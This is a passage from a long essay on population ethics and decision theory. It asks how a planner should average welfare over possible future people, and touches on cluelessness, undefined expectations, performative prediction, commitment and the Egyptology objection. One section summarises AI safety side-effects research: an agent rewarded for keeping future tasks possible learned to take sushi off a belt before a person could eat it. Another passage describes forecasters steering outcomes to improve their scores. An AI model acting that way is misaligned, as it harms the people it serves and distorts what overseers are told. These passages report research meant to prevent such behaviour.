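Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Unlike the PSPACE result, this one unconditionally rules out a polynomial-time method. Solving the problem probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, but 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

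The proof uses a game played on a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two squares are picked at random, and each of two agents is shown one of them. Each agent names a tile without knowing the other's square, and they lose a point if the two tiles break the rules. Forty coin tosses are enough to pick the squares, but because the agents can't communicate, they can be sure of never losing only if both follow the same correct layout for more than a million squares.

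Some problems of this kind are much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) covers special cases, such as those in which agents do not affect one another's circumstances, and gives polynomial-time methods for some in which the agents are trying to reach a goal. But allowing the agents to communicate did not change the worst case in any class the paper considers.

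If there is no last generation, the difficulty is undecidability. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows this for planners with an infinite or indefinite horizon and only probabilistic information about the state. No method, however slow, can correctly determine in every case whether some plan reaches a given value.

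The exact average cannot be computed even if the planner discounts later rewards, but discounting lets her approximate it, because she can stop where the remainder is too small to matter. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after year 400 carries about five millionths of the total weight. A planner who weights future agents only by probability has no discount rate, though a constant yearly risk of extinction would serve as one.

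### Different acts, different people

Even a planner with unlimited computing power would have to decide which probabilities and utilities to put into the sum. That is hard partly because small changes alter who exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that delaying conception by a split second very probably means a different sperm cell and so a different person. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asked how many of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

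Using Ada and Dov as examples was therefore a simplification. If the planner builds the town a day later, Ada probably never exists, and somebody else lives in her house. One couple could have 2^46, or about 70 trillion, genetically different children, counting only the ways their chromosomes can be divided up. Most possible agents exist in such a tiny fraction of futures that the planner can learn nothing useful by following one of them from future to future. The three formulas don't require this, because they use only the number of people in each future and how well those people live.

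This is an advantage over asking whom a policy harms. In Parfit's depletion case, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. Different people would have been born if the community had conserved its resources, so depletion makes nobody worse off, as long as the later lives are worth living. If the numbers of people are similar, all three formulas still count the loss.

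The same sensitivity makes it hard to know what any act will lead to. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of our actions, and that this undermines any morality based on consequences. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects an old reply to this argument, that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay a few other people by seconds, they delay others, and before long someone conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of your stopping.

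You also can't count on the good and bad effects to cancel. If each of *n* independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of *n*. After a million such effects, it averages about 800 units, probably far more than the benefit to the old lady.

Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of the two acts cancel in expectation. For every story in which stopping leads to a tyrant and walking on leads to a saint, there is a mirror-image story in which the outcomes are swapped, and you have no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects therefore contribute nothing to the expected difference in total value between the two acts. In an average, however, the unknown people also appear in the denominator, so they can still change how much the foreseeable effects matter.

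Lenman objects that the argument relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle contradicts itself when applied without restriction. If you know only that someone will take a book of a single colour from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2 when the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version is enough for cases like the old lady's. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, defends the restricted version by arguing that it would be very odd to expect saving a stranger's life to be more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years from now than to prevent one. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to a great many everyday choices.

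It doesn't cover cases in which there are definite reasons on both sides, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. A new town may lead to more schools and inventions, or it may drain water that later towns will need. These possibilities aren't symmetric, and the planner has some evidence about each. Suppose the long-run effect on the total is either +1,000 or −1,000, and her evidence supports any probability between 40% and 60% that it is positive. The expected effect could then be anything from −200 to +200. The town's advantage in the small example, 10 against 9, is negligible by comparison.

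Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, considers a permissive rule for cases of deep uncertainty, on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better according to every reasonable set of probabilities. Under this rule, the planner may either build or not. Mogensen argues that the rule also conflicts with many of the rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to find the causes in which money and effort do the most good. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

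### When there is no average to find

Suppose the planner does settle on a probability for every future. Her expected total may still not exist. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the payoff is 2^n / n, as a gain if *n* is odd and a loss if *n* is even. The possible payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

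1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, the sum of the same terms approaches 1.04. We can get any total by choosing a suitable order, and expected value theory gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

The Cauchy distribution, whose density at a value *v* is 1/(π(1 + v²)), similarly has no defined average, even though it is symmetrical about zero. Extreme values are common enough that the positive half contributes plus infinity and the negative half minus infinity.

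*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the real future may be like this. In his model, life spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from each other. Any cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one, and no local disaster can reach them all. So the risk of extinction no longer works as a discount rate. Larger totals are less likely, but their probability falls too slowly for the expected total to be finite. Life in these clusters might be good or bad on average, so the positive and negative contributions to the expected value are both infinite.

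Wilkinson replaces this model with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a large total *v* falls only as 1/|v|^1.5. If the planner gives this simpler model even one chance in a billion of being true, every option has an undefined expected total. She then can't even conclude that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing when the two options are otherwise the same.

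His argument about totals doesn't affect all three formulas equally. The pooled average fails too, since it divides an undefined total by an infinite expected population. But if there are limits to how good or bad a life can be, the average within each populated future lies between them, so the expected average exists. This is a considerable advantage of the expected average, although it was the most awkward of the three to compute.

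One solution is to let extreme totals, good or bad, count for less and less. Wilkinson shows that this works but prefers to stay neutral about risk. His own solution, Invariant Value Theory, arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best and cuts the same small probability off each end. The option's value is the limit of the probability-weighted sum of the remaining outcomes as the cuts shrink to zero. For the Aquila game this value is 0, as the symmetry suggests. To compare two options, an extended version matches worst outcomes with worst, median with median and best with best, and applies the same procedure to the differences. If saving a life adds 5 to every outcome, for example, the difference is 5 at every point, so saving the life is better by 5.

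One drawback of the theory is that it violates the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of a third option. Cutting equally from both ends may also look arbitrary, though Wilkinson answers that no other way of cutting always values a symmetrical prospect at its centre.

The most important consequence for the planner is that, if the distant future tends to be good, even the slightest increase in the probability of that future is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. She set out to be fair to everyone, but the interests of people alive now would only break ties. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this result. He also allows that our real prospects may be too complicated even for his own extension.

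### Sampling instead of listing

When there are too many futures to evaluate, a common remedy is Monte Carlo sampling. The planner draws futures at random according to their probabilities, works out the total in each, and averages the totals. The errors of the draws partly cancel, by the same square-root rule that applied to the old lady's million effects. The sum of *n* errors grows with the square root of *n*, so their average shrinks as one over the square root of *n*, and a hundred times as many draws make the estimate ten times as accurate.

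In the original town example, the total is 18 or 2 if the planner builds and 10 or 8 if she doesn't. With 260 draws for each option, the typical error in the estimated difference is 0.5, half the true difference of 1. This error doesn't depend on the number of futures, so a tree with 2^365 branches needs no more draws than a tree with four if the totals are equally spread out.

Sampling estimates the value of a plan but does not find the best plan, and more draws do not correct mistaken probabilities. It can also miss rare disasters, since ten thousand draws have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event.

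Sampling fails when the tails are heavy enough. The average of a million draws from the Cauchy distribution is exactly as spread out as a single draw. Wilkinson notes that averages don't settle down for the Aquila game either. In that game, the largest of *n* draws is typically of the order of n², so after dividing by *n* the error is still of the order of *n*. Taking ten times as many draws therefore makes the error about ten times as large. The planner's estimate might stay steady for hours until she drew a single future that outweighed all the others. Discarding the most extreme draws would remove the futures that contain nearly all the people.

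### Assuming a distribution

AI safety researchers faced a small version of the planner's problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from spoiling things that someone might need later. In two papers, they dealt with it by assuming a distribution over what would come next.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent an extra reward for still being able to carry out other tasks after its current one. It treats every possible state of the environment as an equally likely future goal. In simple grid worlds, this taught the agent to walk around a vase instead of breaking it. But it also taught the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it, since more future goals are achievable while the sushi exists. The paper removes that incentive by counting only goals that would have been achievable if the agent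 had done nothing.

Even there, the agent estimated its extra reward from ten sampled tasks, and the exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation did run, and the agent using it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, came closer to averaging over possible agents. When their agent finishes, its reward includes a term for how well others can do from the state it leaves behind:

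α × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Here *s* is the final state, V is one possible measure of how good that state is for whoever acts next, and P(V) is the probability of V. Different Vs can represent different agents or different guesses about one agent. The weight α sets how much the first agent cares about whoever acts next.

In a related experiment, two agents act at the same time, and both need the only key to a workshop. An agent with α = 0 leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other is stuck and scores −123. Once α exceeds 1/90, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's by 90.

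The experimenters supplied the probabilities in these experiments. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to acquire a realistic distribution over other agents' values, or how to compute with one. Most later research has approached the problem differently. Golowich and colleagues, and then Dobson and colleagues, looked for conditions under which planning is feasible once the probabilities are known. Heitzig and Potham's power measure does not require a distribution over people's values.

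Both side-effects papers also take later behaviour as given, but people often change what they do because of a forecast, including a forecast about themselves.

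## When people act on forecasts of later decisions

Suppose the planner's new town lies beside a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built on the plain, and nobody would if they knew the government would let any houses there flood. But once houses are built, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and then the government builds the dams.

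The example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), one of two papers for which they received the 2004 economics Nobel Prize. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose living on the plain is worth 20 more to the settlers than living on the hill, dams would cost taxpayers elsewhere 50, and floods would cost the settlers 80 if there were no dams.

| | Settlers | Everyone together |
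|---|---|---|
| No houses | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and dams | 20 | −30 |
| Houses, no dams | −60 | −60 |

The settlers build on the plain only if they expect dams. Once they have built, the government provides the dams because it prefers −30 to −60. The settlers' expectation is therefore correct, and the country ends up 30 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

The dams come after the houses, yet people build the houses because they forecast the dams, which makes this an anticipatory effect.

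### Planning for people who can forecast

Kydland and Prescott criticised planners who work backwards from the final year, as the council did when it decided about upkeep. That method assumes that what happens now depends only on present and past decisions. The council assumed that a thriving town that received upkeep had a 90% chance of thriving the next year, whatever the council planned to do after that. If shopkeepers leave as soon as they expect upkeep to stop, the 90% is wrong, because the correct figure depends on the plan that the council is trying to find.

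Their two-period model shows exactly what the method leaves out. The government chooses a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂. People make decisions x₁ and later x₂, and S measures how well society does. People make the decision x₁ before the government chooses π₂, but x₁ depends on π₂ because people forecast it. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and adjusts π₂ until a small change would no longer help:

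∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂π₂ = 0

A government that chooses the whole plan at the start has an extra term on the left:

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the value of changing those decisions. By the second period those decisions are past, so the government ignores the term. It does so even though its goals stay the same and it considers every later effect of its choice. Ulysses, by contrast, was time-inconsistent because the Sirens changed what he wanted. Kydland and Prescott explain that future policymakers have no incentive to consider how expectations of their policy affected people's earlier decisions.

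Patents are another of their examples. Once someone has invented a medicine, the best policy is to let every factory copy it. But inventors would invent less if they expected that policy, so governments set the length of a patent in advance.

Their main example is inflation. In their model, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment in per cent is 5 + *e* − *x*, where *e* is expected inflation and *x* is actual inflation, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. Its best choice is then *x* = (5 + *e*)/2. If people expect no inflation, the government creates 2.5% inflation and brings unemployment down to 2.5%. But people who understand the government will expect 2.5% inflation, and the government will then choose 3.75%. Expected and actual inflation are equal only at 5%, where unemployment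 is also 5%. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would do better by its own standards, because unemployment would still be 5% but there would be no inflation.

### An economic Newcomb problem

In *An economic Newcomb problem*, Broome (1989) called the theory of rational expectations, which holds that people's forecasts are right on average, "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The government is like the person choosing between one box and two, and the public is like the predictor. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) notes that Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter had already compared the government's problem to Newcomb's in 1982, and describes how Broome ranked the possible results of expanding the money supply or holding back. The best is an unexpected expansion, which raises employment. The second best is expected restraint, which changes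 nothing. The third is an expected expansion, which only causes inflation. The worst is restraint when people expect an expansion, which causes a recession.

Let these outcomes be worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the government.

| | Public expects low inflation | Public expects high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Government inflates | 3 | 1 |

Inflating is worth one more in either column, so causal decision theory recommends it. Now suppose the public's forecast is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the government makes. Conditional on each choice, the expected payoffs are:

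- Hold back: *q* × 2 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 2*q*
- Inflate: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q*

Holding back does better when *q* is above 0.75. If the public is right nine times in ten, holding back is worth 1.8 and inflating 1.2. In Newcomb's problem the threshold was only 0.5005. In both problems, restraint has the higher conditional payoff when (2*q* − 1) times the value of a favourable forecast exceeds the gain from exploiting it. For the government, a favourable forecast is worth 2 and exploiting it gains 1. For the person with the boxes, the amounts are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

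Real governments are rarely in quite this position. They can read surveys and bond prices, so they often know what the public expects before they decide. The decision then provides little further evidence about expectations, and an evidential theorist may also recommend inflating. Governments also face the same choice repeatedly, and holding back this year may cause people to expect restraint next year, which gives even a causal theorist a good reason to hold back. A causal theorist would also approve of handing the decision to an independent central bank before expectations form. So the policy game shows how harmful the inability to commit can be, but it does little to settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem.

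Weber, too, treats Newcomb's problem as one of commitment. He supposes the agent assigns probability *p* to the predictor being able to change the contents of the box after seeing her choice. With the usual prizes, she should take one box if *p* is at least one in a thousand. The same calculation for the government gives a threshold of one half, because holding back gains 1 if the public can still revise its expectations and loses 1 if it cannot. This is ordinary causal reasoning, since any revised expectations would be an effect of the choice.

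### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People may also respond to a planner's own forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such responses make economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes the economy it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and the answer that came a generation later.

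Suppose the planner announces that a share *p* of the region's families will move to the new town. Families worry about crowding at the wells, so the share that actually moves is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If she announces 90%, only 18% move. If she announces 18%, about 76% move. But if she announces 50%, exactly 50% move.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. The proof is short when the planner forecasts a single share. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. As she raises the forecast from 0% to 100%, the actual share never jumps, so the two must be equal at some point. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and the 5% inflation rate in the previous example is one too.

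The theorem doesn't give the planner a way to find the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the planner would have to know how everybody will react, including how many will believe her. If half the families ignore her and 90% of those move anyway, the correct announcement is about 64%. The result also has limits in more realistic economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved market economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

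She could also use trial and error, announcing each time the share that moved last time. Here the figures swing from 90% to 18%, 76%, 30% and 66%, and eventually settle at 50%. If families reacted more strongly, the swings might never die down. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that repeatedly refitting a predictive model to the latest data converges, under certain conditions on how the model's errors are measured, as long as people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Kydland and Prescott had found a similar pattern in examples where a government keeps re-estimating the economy and adjusting its policy. Most of these examples settled on the consistent but inferior policy, and in some the adjustments made the economy less stable.

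Palacio-Vera calls people who want to do what others do "trackers", and people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits". Among trackers, several forecasts may be self-consistent. If depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, they rush to the bank and the forecast comes true, but a forecast of calm would also have come true if they had believed it. When all trackers believe the same forecaster, that forecaster partly decides what will happen.

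People's responses can also change abruptly at a cutoff. School counsellors, for example, often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a certain level. Suppose that level is 50%, and a pupil has a 45% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it. No forecast for this pupil can be accurate, because any forecast below 50% brings help, which raises the chance to 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more leaves it at 45%. But if there are many such pupils, the forecaster can choose one in five at random and predict just under 50% for them and just over 50% for the rest. On average, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50% of the pupils will then graduate, as forecast.

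Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that randomising in this way always works for bounded outcomes, however abruptly people respond, and that a forecaster can efficiently learn suitable forecasts from experience. He also warned that these may be bad forecasts to make. The school's forecasts are right on average only because four pupils in five go without help that would have raised their chances. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than any forecast up to 50%, and one point less likely than any higher forecast. Random forecasts close to 50% are right on average but leave the event about 50% likely. A forecast of 0% would reduce its probability to 1% and the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.01.

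Forecasters who want a good score may therefore prefer forecasts that are not self-consistent. Suppose a bank charges lower interest to borrowers it considers more likely to repay, so that a borrower's chance of repaying is 0.6 + 0.2*f*, where *f* is the bank's forecast. A forecast of 75% is self-consistent and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% is too high, since only about 77% repay, but its error is slightly smaller, at 0.1833, because repayment has become more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

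Better scoring rules don't remove the incentive. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied rules that reward honesty when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They showed that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, under fairly mild assumptions. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found that self-consistent forecasts can be arbitrarily worse than the best achievable.

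This affects the planner's average, which requires a probability for each future. If she publishes her probabilities, the true ones may change, and she must choose between forecasts that come true and forecasts that lead to better lives.

### When both sides forecast

So far, people have reacted to the planner's forecast in some fixed way. Forecasting what they will do is harder when they are also trying to forecast her. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. If both could somehow predict perfectly, there would be a contradiction, because whichever player was going to lose would switch.

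*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to avoid this in theory. It describes an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

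That last exception prevents the contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

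Causal decision theorists with access to the same reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. When a game has several equilibria, the one they play depends on which oracle they share.

Closing the regress does not help the government in the policy game. If the public's only aim is to forecast correctly, the only equilibrium is that the government inflates and the public expects it to. The government then receives a payoff of 1, when it could have had 2.

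Fallenstein and colleagues assume that players can work out what each action would lead to. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to players who have to learn each other's strategies. These players can learn only if they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, which is difficult to guarantee when the others are learning too. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow and the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. They prove that players who learn in suitable ways come close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the rules of the game in advance.

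The oracle they use is limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers but cannot determine how close they are. A planner who relied on it would never know when a guess was accurate enough to act on.

### Changing how one is counted

People who know how a planner will count them can change the size of their population in response. Suppose a later council will divide 1,200 litres of water a day equally among everyone alive, and two villages have 100 people each. Each village expects 600 litres. If one village doubles its population, it gets 800 litres and the other gets 400. If both double, each village gets 600 litres again, but each person gets three litres instead of six. A council that maximised total welfare would create a similar incentive to grow when it decided where to put the wells.

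People can also misreport how strong their preferences are. If Ada prefers the northern site for a well by 3, and Ben and Cleo each prefer the southern site by 2, the southern site has the higher total. Ada can reverse this by doubling all her utilities. Her choices between lotteries wouldn't reveal the exaggeration, because doubling her utilities doesn't change which lotteries she prefers. Ben and Cleo may then do the same, until the sum is meaningless. In a similar problem, people change their characteristics to get a better result from a scoring system. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction.

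Forecasts also change how much people invest. Suppose each of two villages can give up ten sacks of grain now to have fifteen in the next drought. A village that expects to keep all fifteen expects to gain five by saving. If it expects the council to share all stored grain equally between the villages, it expects to get back only seven and a half of its own fifteen sacks, and so to lose two and a half. Neither village then saves, although each would gain five if both did.

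So a planner judging a way of averaging has to consider both what it would lead her to choose once people's numbers, preferences and savings were settled, and what people would do if they expected her to use it. A government has to consider the same kind of effect when it sets the length of patents. When the drought comes, the planner may still be tempted to share out the grain.

### Rewards from the far future

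The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has applied the same reasoning to how humanity should divide resources if extremely capable AI arrives and things go well. His first answer is that people could ask the AI, but he thinks the question is worth discussing now because people's expectations about the division affect what they do beforehand.

Hubinger compares four ways of dividing the resources. Dividing them in proportion to what people already control would encourage a scramble for control of AI at the expense of making it safe. Giving everyone now alive an equal share would encourage people to spread their ideals and create more people who share them. Doing whatever produces the most good, with no special weight for existing people, would in his view create no particular incentive. Rewarding people for the social value they created in the past would create the best incentives, but they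 might use the rewards badly. He favours some mixture of the last two.

Even rewards for past value could encourage recklessness. In an example from one reply to Hubinger, someone can either try to save the world herself, with a 10% chance of success, or leave it to somebody else who has a 15% chance. If success brings an enormous reward and failure leaves nobody to punish her, a selfish person will try it herself. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on how good her decision was given what she knew, which is much harder to assess afterwards than whether the world survived.

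Hubinger calls the influence of the later division on present choices acausal, and says it works only if people think about the division now. That condition shows that the influence is anticipatory, because it comes from their forecast of the division, whether or not that forecast is right. By contrast, the two sisters deciding whether to visit their mother don't need to forecast anything for their decisions to vary together.

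The term "acausal" fits better from the point of view of whoever divides the resources later. By then, people have already acted, and rewarding them cannot change what they did. The later decision-maker is like a government deciding whether to honour a patent on an existing medicine, except that there may be no future inventors to encourage. If she rewards past people because they would have behaved worse had they not expected a reward, she is evaluating her decision by reference to theirs, which she can no longer affect.

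She may also know exactly what they expected, since their writing about it may survive. Her choice would then tell her nothing new about their forecast, so an evidential theorist would have no more reason than a causal one to reward them for the sake of that forecast. The case for rewarding them would have to rest on the policy she would have wanted to follow before she knew any of this. People today who hope for a reward are therefore betting on which decision theory she will accept and on how accurate their forecast of her is.

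## How an average ties separate decisions together

On the flood plain, a forecast connected the settlers' decision with the government's, but some averages connect decisions without one. They make one choice better or worse depending on how other people fare, even though the choice doesn't affect those people.

These averages are not separable. A way of ranking outcomes is separable if one can compare two options without knowing anything about the agents whom neither option affects. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the paper by Tarsney and Thomas that supplied the earlier example of A and B, states this as a test. If population X is better than population Y, then X plus any third population Z must be better than Y plus Z. Total utility passes because Z adds the same amount to both sides, but average utility fails. One person at 6 has a higher average than two people at 5, but adding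 three people at 0 to each population reverses the ranking, since the averages become 1.5 and 2.

The three formulas for averaging over possible agents differ in how far this effect reaches. The expected total doesn't link decisions across times or futures. The expected average takes a separate average for each future, so a choice that affects only one future changes only that future's term. But the denominator of that term counts everyone who ever lives in that future, including people who have already died. The pooled average has a single denominator for everyone in all futures, so even people in a future that never comes about can change which option is best.

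### The dead in the denominator

McMahan objected in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981) that if we average over everyone who ever lives, whether someone should have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit moved the example to ancient Egypt, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection. If the Egyptians lived very well, a child born today is more likely to lower the average. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to whether to have children.

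McMahan gives an example in which such research reverses a decision. Ten thousand living people each have a utility of 1, and a planner can add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller group to 5.45, so she chooses the smaller. Then she discovers records of a million people from the recent past, who also each had a utility of 1. With them included, the larger group gives an average of 1.36 and the smaller group 1.05, so she changes her mind, even though she has learned nothing new about anyone her decision affects.

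Hurka (1982) gives a more drastic case in *Average Utilitarianisms*. Suppose that past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and that future lives will contain only 90,000 because the climate has changed. The best lives today contain 1,000, so these future people would be wonderfully happy. But each of them would lower the average, so maximizing the average would require people to stop having children and let humanity die out.

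The problem remains if the average leaves out past lives, because, as Parfit points out, the distant future has the same effect. If life will be extremely good for many centuries, a child born now is more likely to lower the average of present and future lives. If only people who live after the decision count, killing everyone but the best-off would raise the average.

Another approach is to average within shorter periods and add up the results. Hurka considers averaging the happiness of everyone alive at each moment. This doesn't imply that we should cause extinction, since an empty future adds nothing to the sum, but it does imply that we should kill a person who enjoys 900 units a year in a world where almost everyone else enjoys 1,000. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) avoids this by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same period. Killing someone doesn't remove her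 from her birth cohort, and the Egyptians belong to other cohorts.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that being born at the same time is a poor reason for one life to bear on another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider how well the Egyptians of her day were doing, although neither people could have known that the other existed. If animals count, parents today might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, because a happy child would raise the average of a smaller cohort more.

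They also found a worse fault, which is that the sum of cohort averages can rise when everyone becomes worse off. Suppose the first cohort has two people, with welfare of 21 and 31, and the second has one person, with welfare of 11. The cohort averages are 26 and 11, and their sum is 37. If the person at 21 is instead born later, in the second cohort, and all three people are worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. Neither a plain total nor a plain average would count this as an improvement.

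### Steering a later agent

Each agent could ignore everyone she can no longer affect, which Tarsney and Thomas call a causal domain restriction. This creates conflict between agents at different times when each maximises an average. It does exclude the Egyptians from the average, and it may seem sensible to leave out people for whom nothing can be done.

That is what happens to A and B. Before B chooses between three people at 5 and one at 6, A creates one of two people. The first would have welfare 0 and die before B acts. The second would live later and have welfare −1. Everyone involved lies in A's future, so A evaluates the results by the overall average:

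| | B creates three people at 5 | B creates one person at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A creates the earlier person, at 0 | 3.75 | 3 |
| A creates the later person, at −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The top-left outcome is the best, but A can't get it. If A creates the earlier person, she is dead by the time B chooses, so B leaves her out of the average and creates the single person. If A creates the later person, B has to include her and creates the three. A is therefore choosing between averages of 3 and 3.5, and creates the later person, at −1. B would also have preferred the top left, which by B's own count averages 5 rather than 3.5. Although A and B have the same values and full information, they create a worse life than they needed to.

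A's choice is anticipatory because it depends on a forecast of what B will do. But the forecast matters only because B's ranking depends on whether someone unaffected by either of B's options is present. If both agents maximised total welfare, B would create the three people whatever A chose, and A would have no reason to choose the worse life. The conflict also disappears if B counts the dead person, because B then compares 3.75 with 3.

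The 2020 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* concludes more generally that an earlier agent in this position will accept some loss of welfare to delay important events so that later agents still have to count them. A single person who acts as both agents could avoid the problem by sticking to a plan, but separate generations can't rely on that.

The restriction also needs a justification. Making the world better is an obvious reason to act, but it is harder to see why anyone should make the part of the world in her own future better on average if this makes the whole world worse. A planner who averages within a future therefore has two unattractive options. She can let the dead influence her decisions, or she can leave them out and risk working against her successors.

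### Two sides of a coin

The pooled average creates links between people who could never meet. Suppose a fair coin decides between two futures. Tails contains ten agents with utility 4, and someone there can add ten more with utility 5. Heads contains ten agents whose lives are already settled. Whether the agent in Tails should add the ten people depends on how good those lives in Heads would have been:

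| | Pooled average without the extra ten | Pooled average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Heads has ten agents at 8 | 60/10 = 6 | 85/15 ≈ 5.67 |
| Heads has ten agents at 2 | 30/10 = 3 | 55/15 ≈ 3.67 |

She should leave the ten out in the first case and add them in the second. Under the other two formulas, she should add them in both cases, because doing so raises the expected total by 25 and the expected average by 0.25, whatever happens in Heads.

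The dependence in this example comes entirely from dividing by a total that includes both the Heads and Tails groups. The agent in Tails isn't responding to a forecast, nobody is forecasting her, and her choice isn't evidence about anyone in Heads.

The strength of the link depends on how likely Heads is and how many people live there. With ten agents at 8 in Heads, the pooled average before any addition is 4 plus four times the probability of Heads, so adding people at 5 lowers the average if that probability is above 1/4. A less likely future can have the same effect if enough people live in it. If Heads has a probability of only 1% but contains 10,000 people at 8, the pooled average starts at 7.64, and adding ten people at 5 in Tails lowers it to 7.42. The people in Tails, which is 99% likely, should then refuse to create people at 5, even though they themselves live at 4.

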